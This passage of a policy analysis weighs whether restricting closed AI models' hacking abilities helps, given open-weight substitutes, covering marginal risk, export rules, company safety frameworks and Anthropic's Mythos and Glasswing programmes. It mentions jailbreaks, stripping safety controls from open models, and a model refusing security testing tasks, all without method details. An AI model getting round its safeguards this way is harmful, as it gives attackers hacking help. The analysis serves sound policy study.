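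However, the novice may never have had access to the closed model's full abilities. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Someone who doesn't know how to get around a refusal could therefore get more help from the weaker model.

A state hacking unit has experts, money and its own data centres. Its staff can plan an operation and give the model one short task at a time, so the relevant lag is closer to the four months AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks than to the almost seven months on a complete network attack. The unit can also train the model on its own collection of exploits and run it in its own data centres, where nobody outside sees its targets. A restriction on a closed model is therefore likely to delay the unit less than it delays the novice, although governments worry more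 about the unit.

Even if GLM-5.2, an open model, found the same security flaws as a closed model, a hospital might not be able to use it. The hospital's security team needs to find weaknesses in its own systems without exposing patient data. An open model on the hospital's own servers suits that purpose, and no filter will flag a legitimate scan as an attack. Hugging Face, which employs AI engineers, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, The Next Web reports. But a hospital with a few security staff might have no suitable servers, nobody to maintain a harness, and purchasing rules that exclude a Chinese model.

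A restriction that applies to everyone may set defenders back more than attackers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If both lose access to a closed model, the gang may find a replacement first. If approved defenders keep their access, as in Anthropic's programmes for security teams, a hospital with approval doesn't need a replacement.

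### Why an attacker may prefer the weaker model

An attacker who uses a closed model leaves a record with a company that may ban the account or inform the police. A ban in the middle of an operation can be worse than never having had the model. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware avoids these risks and can remove the model's refusals. R Street reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove the safety controls from a Chinese open model.

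Safeguards also reduce the advantage that a closed model's greater capability gives an attacker. If a closed model would complete a task in 60% of runs but its safeguards stop five runs out of six, the attacker succeeds in 10% of runs. An open model with a 10% success rate and no safeguards is equally useful to the attacker, even though a capability test with safeguards off would put it far behind. Better safeguards on closed models can therefore push attackers towards open models before those models have caught up in capability.

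Whether an attacker chooses an open model over a closed one depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. An attacker who knows a reliable jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards) can use most of the closed model's ability and may accept the risk of a ban, especially if the account uses stolen or false details.

### Rival closed models

Another company's closed model can also replace a restricted one. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview didn't apply to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in hacking ability in the same month. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, arrived more than four months later. The gap between open and closed models can therefore overstate how long a restriction on a single company keeps an ability out of reach.

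GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so mainly legitimate users and attackers who could get around those safeguards could use it as a substitute. Some developers' safeguards are weaker than others'. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker whom Anthropic turns away may find it easier to jailbreak a rival's closed model than to run an open one.

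American rivals' models would not count as foreign availability. There is also a practical reason to treat them differently from open models, because the same government can extend a restriction to them and their developers can fix a jailbreak after someone reports it. Neither is possible for an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Which models offenders use

Threat reports show that many offenders still use closed models, despite the monitoring. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It analyzes prompt logs that Cisco's security group Talos collected from the machines of attackers who were running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Because the logs didn't come from an AI company, they can include misuse that the company missed.

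Anthropic's report on misuse covers December 2025 to August 2026. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) lists seven areas from the report, including hacking, scams, surveillance and biological misuse, and says that offenders used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions. In one case, hackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*). They chose a closed model even though a cheap open one ought to be attractive for a job of that size.

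State groups use closed models as well. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims. Google has repeatedly disrupted attempts to misuse Gemini. So even groups that could probably afford their own hardware sometimes choose convenience over secrecy. They may use closed models for research that looks harmless and do the incriminating work elsewhere, in which case closed developers' reports would show only the research.

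Some criminals use a closed model without knowing it. Google found that Xanthorox, sold on criminal marketplaces as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial models. Restricting those models could therefore affect Xanthorox customers who have never dealt with the models' developers. The seller could switch the service to an open model without telling its customers.

Some evidence points the other way. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from June, claims that hackers are boycotting the three main closed chatbots en masse, apparently because the models refuse too many of their requests. The logs from Talos make a general boycott hard to believe, but some groups may have stopped using these chatbots.

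Nobody can calculate open models' share of misuse from these reports. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on what people do with Gemini. An offender who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware appears in neither company's records. The Talos study concerns cloud-based AI, so it would also miss models running locally. A mention of Claude Code in a log doesn't prove that someone used Claude, since people can run open models in Claude Code, as Iozzo did when testing them.

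The evidence is good enough to conclude that not all serious offenders have moved to open models, so some have something to lose when a developer restricts a closed one. But it is little help in predicting what they would do after a restriction, because most of it comes from a period when they could still use closed models. Investigators with logs from offenders' machines could compare the weeks before and after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and see whether people who had used Fable 5 moved to an open model, a rival closed one or an older version of Claude.

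## Marginal risk and its place in law and policy

Restricting a closed model can prevent only the harm that people would not have caused by other means. This extra harm is the model's marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase harm from intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search.

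They were asking whether developers should publish a model's weights. For a restricted closed model, the question is how much harm public access would add, given what people can already use. The calculation is the same. If H(S) is the expected harm when a set of tools S is available, the marginal risk of a model m is

H(S with m) − H(S)

The result depends heavily on what S contains. Suppose two models are equally dangerous and attackers can switch between them freely. Removing either one alone prevents no harm, so each has a marginal risk of zero, but removing both might prevent a lot of harm.

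### The six-step analysis

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

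They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models increased the risk, though that did not make them wrong.

They also worked through two examples. They found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on an ordinary phone. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose.

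The second finding is from February 2024 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, now that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on Firefox. But the sixth step shows which assumptions behind the low rating need to be checked again. These were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

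Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and such organisations benefit from a test that requires critics to prove additional harm. But the idea has much wider support. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 government report, cites favourable comments from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as well as from Meta and Microsoft.

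### How the baseline changes the answer

The significance of GLM-5.3's results on ExploitBench depends heavily on what they are compared with. In the Japanese government test, the model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, on seven of 41 browser flaws. The other figures below come from the joint British and American assessment in July, which may have allowed more attempts.

| Baseline | Flaws exploited at this level | What GLM-5.3 adds |
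|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model | 0 | A new ability |
| Best US closed models, as evaluators tested them | 20 on average | Nothing |
| The same closed models, as the public gets them | Depends on how often attackers get past the safeguards | Anything from nothing to a new ability |
| The internet without AI | Depends on the attacker's skill | A lot for a novice, less for an expert |

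These are differences in capability, and a risk estimate would also need to include who would use the capability and against whom. Even so, the table supports both the claim that GLM-5.3 changed nothing and the claim that it gave criminals something new.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. The better a closed model's safeguards work, the more risk an open model can add, even if it is months behind the frontier.

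*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive pre-release testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the closed frontier, which open models hardly ever do. These measures would therefore not cover the more worrying case of an open model that trails the best closed models but is the first to offer a dangerous ability that no developer can block people from using. The framework does recommend fixed triggers for repeating the comparison with closed models after release. A comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm a model will do, because users may later remove its safeguards or train it further.

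A sensible baseline for a decision to restrict a closed model includes whatever the decision-maker cannot change. Anthropic could not withdraw OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so when Anthropic decides alone, GPT-5.5 belongs in the baseline. The US government can restrict both companies, so it should ask what restricting both would achieve. Neither Anthropic nor the government can recall GLM-5.3, so it belongs in everyone's baseline.

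### The ratchet objection

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one. Suppose ten releases each raise expected harm by 7% over the level just before. An evaluator who assesses each release this way finds only a small increase each time, but after all ten, expected harm has almost doubled (1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.97).

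For example, OpenAI argued for publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 partly on the grounds that at least one open model was already about as capable in biology. The next developer could cite gpt-oss in the same way.

A single decision can affect only the next release, because nobody can undo earlier ones. But a government usually makes a rule that will cover many releases. A rule that clears every model adding less than 10% would clear all ten in the example, so the government should judge the rule by the total increase. It can do this by keeping a second baseline fixed at a certain date and reporting the change since then alongside the change since the last release.

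Another reply is that defences improve. Once people have fixed the flaws that one model can find, that model is less dangerous than it was at release, and the next one starts from a lower level of harm, so the ten increases don't simply add up. How far this helps depends on whether defenders keep up. This reply is stronger for software, which companies can patch, than for biology, where new vaccines or laboratory rules take much longer.

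NTIA accepted the marginal approach but rejected the conclusion that developers may publish an unsafe open model "as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". It wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models.

The objection is weaker against lifting a restriction on a closed model than against publishing weights. If a government lifts the restriction because an open model has caught up, and later finds that it misjudged the open model, it can reimpose the restriction. Doing so would end access to the closed model, though it would not undo the harm done in the meantime.

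### NTIA's 2024 report on open weights

In 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

NTIA defined marginal risk more strictly than Kapoor and colleagues did. To qualify, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA admitted that such risks were hard to assess. Researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might come too late for the restriction to be imposed.

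NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but also did not show "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence in the meantime, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act when a model crosses one. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses.

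NTIA wanted to monitor, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI now estimate this lag. Critics of restriction see a short lag as a reason not to bother restricting a closed model, but NTIA saw it as a reason for officials to work faster, because a government that wanted to keep a capability out of open-weight models had to act before the first one had it.

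The report's appendix uses a grid to show how a threshold might work for weapons. One axis is the least qualified person who could build the weapon with a model's help, from someone with a specialised doctorate to an average adult. The other is how hard it is to get the materials. When the materials are heavily regulated, the appendix suggests restricting both open weights and access to closed models if an average adult could build the weapon, and doing nothing if only someone with a specialised doctorate could. In between, officials could choose to control the materials instead of the models.

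NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the real thresholds. Still, the grid oddly has no place for marginal risk. Officials would look up how dangerous a model is, but they would have to check separately whether another model is already just as dangerous. NTIA gave no figure for how large the difference between the models should be.

NTIA also wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks. CAISI has since provided part of that capacity, but no published US rule sets a threshold for its figures or ties a response to them.

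### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, US export rules included a comparison between closed and open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 15, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first export controls on model weights.

The controls covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. BIS would normally approve licences for the United States' close allies and partners and refuse them for everyone else, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The rule also covered weights produced abroad in facilities equipped with certain chips subject to US controls (BIS, 2025).

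Citing NTIA's report, BIS exempted open models, so companies could send the weights abroad without a licence. A second exemption depended on the gap between open and closed models. BIS did not control a closed model if its developer had trained it with less computing than the most advanced open model had needed. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, this applied even to closed models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

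Suppose the most advanced open model was trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would be exempt from the control, but one trained with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> would not. If someone then published a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the second closed model would become exempt too, without a new decision by BIS. The rationale is that nobody has much reason to steal the weights of a weaker model when a stronger one is free to download.

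This is an unusually clear legal version of the marginal argument, but training computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. A developer with better methods can match a rival's model using less computation. If an open model had caught up that way, the closed model would have stayed under legal control even though a substitute existed. The measure would also have missed most of what was new about GLM-5.3, because the further training behind its hacking ability added to the total computation, but probably not in proportion to the new danger.

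Computation has the advantage that a company can usually calculate it without a long series of tests. Under the rule, companies could classify their own models using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS to decide. A capability test would have been closer to the rule's purpose, but it would have raised the disputes about benchmarks and test conditions.

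The second exemption worked as the ratchet, since every stronger open release freed more closed models. That was reasonable for this rule, because BIS wanted to stop rivals from obtaining weights. It stated that the rule "imposes no new restrictions" on access to models through apps and programming interfaces. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore have kept using a closed American model online, even if it could never have got a licence to hold the weights.

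The exemption was never tested in practice, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials objected to the burden on American companies and to the second-tier status the rule gave many friendly countries. The rescission is therefore not evidence that comparing closed models with open ones failed.

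### Clauses in company safety frameworks

AI companies also use marginal comparisons when they decide on their own safeguards. Leading developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the protections each one requires. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all let the company consider, to some extent, what other developers have done, but in different ways. The companies revise these documents often, so the clauses below are accurate only as of the dates given.

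OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a system with a highly dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

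The corresponding footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 lets the company lower its required safeguards if a rival has reached, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate.

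Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. It recommends its measures to the whole industry, some of which do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says the company's own adoption may depend on what others do. The comparison is with rivals' precautions more than their models' abilities.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 uses marginal risk to define its highest risk level. A model reaches that level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of several catastrophic scenarios. If people could do the same with tools they already had, the model would not meet the definition, however capable it was. Meta was publishing its leading models' weights at the time, so interpreting "uniquely" to exclude more models would have helped its business.

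Without these clauses, a company might have to keep expensive safeguards on an ability everyone can download for free, and may lose customers without protecting anyone. But the clauses make the ratchet more likely, because two developers can each cite the other as a reason to do less. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer slows this down but would not stop it, because being more protective than an open model with no working safeguards is a very low standard.

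In all four cases, the company itself decides whether the condition holds, and it has an interest in the answer. Because estimates for a single model can range from two months to eight, the company could usually find a credible test to support either conclusion. A clause would be harder to abuse if it relied on an outside body's comparison and named the test in advance.

Anthropic kept its safeguards on hacking after the release of GLM-5.3, which was an obvious occasion to relax them. It concluded in September 2026 that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived without effective protection, but in November it still required security teams to go through verification to use Mythos 5.2 without the usual cyber blocks. By then, its newest models were well ahead of Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 was no longer a good substitute for what Anthropic was restricting.

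### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI. Duque (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, describes it as promising a light touch. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model shortly afterwards and worked with them to reduce the risks.

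Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Around June 10, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models by qualified outsiders in four areas, including hacking and biological weapons, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Two days later the government acted, but it used a measure other than mandatory testing.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the letter required a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Duque notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

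HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. It reversed the approach of the Diffusion Rule in two ways. First, BIS controlled the weights in 2025 but did not restrict online use, whereas in 2026 the government restricted use even though the weights stayed where they were. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes what crosses the border in such a case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Second, the 2025 rule let companies from the United States and its closest partners share controlled weights with their permanent foreign employees, but in 2026 such employees could not even use the models.

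The government gave little official explanation for its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, which cited "national security authorities". Bloomberg printed the letter on June 16. Anthropic said the order did not name the specific security problem. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, but Duque writes that the underlying facts are in dispute.

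If the paperwork did not identify the dangerous ability, it cannot have shown that the ability was unavailable elsewhere. Critics outside the executive branch made the argument about substitutes: security specialists and the four members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Secretary. AI Village, which helped draft an open letter of June 14, accepted that governments may regulate AI companies but wanted a more transparent process (*On Fable and Export Controls*, 2026).

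The Commerce Department eased the block, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1. No official explanation of the order or its reversal appears to include a comparison with other models, though officials may have made one in private. CAISI, which is part of the same department, had published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro only weeks before.

A comparison with open-weight models might have helped the government's case. AISI later placed DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models available on June 12, at least five months behind closed models in hacking. GLM-5.2, released four days after the order, at best matched closed models from February. None of the open-weight models that AISI or CAISI tested, then, was close to Fable 5's full hacking ability during the 19 days of the order.

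GPT-5.5, which the order did not restrict, was a better substitute for an attacker who could get past its safeguards. The order therefore probably prevented much less than the gap between open and closed models suggests. It may have prevented even less if the jailbreak exposed only a modest skill, as the security specialists maintained, because many models would then have been good enough substitutes.

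The order also drew attention to alternatives. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". A marginal comparison that counts only prevented misuse omits such drawbacks.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

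While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners first. OpenAI agreed without a formal order. The request was about timing, and a short delay can be useful even if substitutes will arrive soon. But the public accounts don't mention any comparison with other models either.

The executive order's voluntary framework was meant to make such decisions more regular. It gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any intention to license models. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review can be when export controls may follow. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, goes further and describes the result as licensing in practice.

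According to The Next Web, the framework covers the hacking risks of certain closed models but reportedly has not covered open-source models so far. The news site Forkast adds that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their developers release them, and that the administration has said this exclusion could change as the technology advances. Both reports warrant some caution because The Information wrote in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

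There are practical reasons for the exclusion. The government can't restrict weights that people have already downloaded, and a voluntary agreement with American companies would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. But officials can still download open models and test them, as CAISI does, and they need to know what the best ones can do before restricting a closed model. They could leave open models out of the restrictions and still include them in the comparison.

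A review can make a difference for an American open model that has not yet been released. Amazon could have delayed Ergo if a review had found a serious danger, but only before publishing it. By NTIA's reasoning, the most useful time to examine an open model is before its release. A framework that reviews only closed models misses this chance, even though closed models are the ones whose developers can still correct a mistake after release.

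### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison that the news site Transformer published on December 4, all three include a regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

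These main provisions address whether a model is dangerous, but not whether people would still have an equally dangerous alternative if it were blocked. The regulator could still compare the model with its substitutes when deciding what counts as dangerous or which measure to use, and the detailed drafting will determine whether it must.

If a strict substitute test in law required the regulator to prove that no comparable model existed anywhere, a developer could delay a decision for months with evidence about foreign models, as exporters did in the old foreign availability cases. A duty to publish the comparison, without making it decisive, would avoid most of that delay.

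### The rules compared

| Rule or decision | What it compares | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Open weights with closed models, other technologies and earlier open releases | Federal agencies | Possible limits on weights or closed access; recommendations only |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Training computation of a closed model with that of the most advanced open one | The exporter, with official guidance, or BIS | Weaker closed models escape the licence requirement; rescinded before companies had to comply |
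| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Its safeguards with those of a rival that has released a dangerous system | OpenAI | It may reduce safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic policy, May 2025 | Its safeguards with those of a rival at or near a dangerous capability | Anthropic | It may reduce safeguards and must acknowledge the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind framework, February 2025 | Its precautions with the rest of the industry's | Google DeepMind | It may not adopt some measures |
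| Meta framework, February 2025 | What a model enables with what people can already do | Meta | A model that adds nothing unique stays below the highest risk level |
| Order of June 12, 2026 | No published comparison | Unknown | Licence needed for foreign access; both models offline until July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 request, June 2026 | No published comparison | Unknown | Limited first release |
| Voluntary framework, 2026 | Reportedly reviews closed models only | The US government | Possible pressure to delay or limit a release |
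| Three bills, December 2026 | No substitute test among the main provisions | A new Commerce regulator | Power to block dangerous models |

Only the Diffusion Rule would have changed a company's legal duties automatically when an open model overtook a closed one. It could do so because it used a number companies already had. A modern version based on capability would need an agreed test for each danger, an evaluator that both the government and the developers accept, and a margin of error. If GLM-5.3 scored 52% and the restricted model 57%, for instance, the rule would have to specify in advance whether GLM-5.3 had caught up.

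## What a delay of a few months is worth

Suppose officials agree on a test, and it shows that an open-weight model will match a restricted one in four months. They still have to decide whether the delay is worth having. That depends on what the restriction prevents and what losses it causes each month, and on whether anyone uses the time to prepare. People who call restriction futile tend to treat the answer as obvious.

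### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these things interact:

net benefit = L × (e × h × (1 − s) − c) + A − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Lag in months | 4 or 8 |
| h | Monthly harm if anyone could use the closed model freely | 100 |
| s | Average share of that harm people could cause anyway with substitutes | 0.6 |
| e | Share of the remaining harm that the restriction stops | 0.8 |
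| c | Monthly cost of the restriction | 40 |
| A | Later harm avoided because defenders prepared during the delay | 0 or 120 |
| F | One-off cost, such as setting up a licensing office | 0 |

In this invented example, attackers cause 100 units of harm a month, where a unit could be a million dollars. They could cause 60 of those units without the model. The restriction prevents 80% of the other 40, or 32 units, but costs 40, for a net loss of 8 a month. The total loss is 32 units with a four-month lag and 64 with an eight-month lag. A longer lag therefore makes the restriction worse in this example, though both sides usually assume the opposite.

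Now suppose defenders use the delay to fix their systems, and this cuts harm by 10 a month for a year after the open model arrives. Then A is 120, and the four-month restriction gains 88.

The share of harm that substitutes already permit matters just as much. The lag is four months in every row below.

| s | Balance each month | Total without preparation | Total with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
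| 0.2 | +24 | +96 | +216 |
| 0.4 | +8 | +32 | +152 |
| 0.6 | −8 | −32 | +88 |
| 0.8 | −24 | −96 | +24 |
| 1.0 | −40 | −160 | −40 |

A short lag alone isn't enough to decide whether to restrict a model. The formula is crude because it keeps A the same for any lag, although defenders can do more in eight months than in four. If each month of delay produced 30 units of later benefit, each month in the original example would bring a net gain of 22 units, and a longer lag would be better.

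### Whether an open model comes soon, and whether attackers switch

The futility argument assumes that an equally capable open-weight model will arrive soon. This was true for building exploits, since GLM-5.3 came less than five months after Mythos Preview. But no open-weight model has yet matched Mythos Preview at reliably attacking whole networks.

The value of a five-month delay depends on how much time defenders need. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. By convention, finders publish the details about 45 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it. GLM-5.3's weights appeared at the end of August, so a flaw had to reach the software's maintainers by about the end of June for both steps to finish first. That left almost three months for finding and reporting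 flaws. A five-month delay is therefore useful to a browser maker, but probably not to a hospital that has to replace old equipment.

The next premise is that people who would have misused the closed model will switch to the open one. Logs and threat reports suggest that many serious offenders haven't switched so far. If some never switch, perhaps because they can't run a large model, a restriction keeps preventing harm after the lag ends, and the formula underestimates its benefit.

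A better argument on the other side is that attackers don't need the restricted model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A private AI agent could transform it by helping with many tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and a model at GLM-5.2's level could already provide that help. If Saxe is right, s was high from June 2026, whatever the lag to Mythos Preview.

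### Harm prevented in the meantime

Critics also say that a restriction prevents little harm before the open model arrives. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to have outperformed Mythos in several tests.

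Anthropic concedes part of this, writing that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and that these models are worse at exploiting flaws. The evaluations of exploit-building support the claim about exploitation. So in April, s was probably high for finding ordinary bugs and much lower for turning them into attacks.

Mozilla's experience also suggests some advantage in finding bugs. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and a comparison with GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, would have been better evidence about substitutes.

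I don't think anyone can put a number on h. The four premises also leave out A, the main reason supporters give for wanting a delay.

### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this preparation period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It is the limited time when we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but they can't do it yet.

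Toner distinguishes policies that concern the frontier, where the best model costs more to train each year, from policies that concern a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reproduce each year. Keeping novices from hacking a power grid means restricting a fixed level. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large enough plot of land a suspect. A permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective over time. A temporary one avoids this problem, but it only helps if people use the time.

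Governments and developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide access, and evaluators can make it start sooner by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier. If evaluators forecast the capability three months before the closed model is ready, and open models lag closed ones by four months, defenders have seven months.

The early start matters most in biology. Toner's examples of preparation there include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. For cybersecurity, they include teaching operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a large attack. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these examples as a sketch. A vaccine programme takes years, so four months of restriction adds little unless the work began long before.

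Toner also says the strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together, if the buffer is too short, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Better harnesses and further training can have this effect on downloaded models.

A similar idea appears in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that limits on who can develop or access AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and obstruct good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes complementing such limits with measures that reduce the harm done when a capability spreads to a given extent.

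Even a blunt argument that restriction is futile can lend support to a short delay. A June 2026 column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments tighten security in public and private systems instead. It also calls that task "a heavy lift". If it is, a few more months would help the people doing it.

AISI's "preparation time" is narrower than Toner's buffer because it covers only what defenders can do with the best closed models. A restriction doesn't create this time, because a closed model on general sale with working safeguards would give defenders the same months and let more of them take part. Only the preparation that the restriction adds belongs in A.

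The case for restricting access is therefore strongest while safeguards are poor. Anthropic wrote in May that it was holding back models like Mythos Preview because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. On June 9 it put Fable 5 on general sale with filters. One benefit of the delay was that Anthropic had two months to build those filters.

### Project Glasswing

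Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders use a head start. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public. By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

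Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before malicious actors had comparable models. It did give them a head start in finding flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outsiders can follow this part of the work in a running record that Anthropic publishes and calls a ledger.

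| Date in 2026 | Findings in open-source software | Recorded as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers |
| September | 26,153 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| Early November | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger |

The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity wrote both for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

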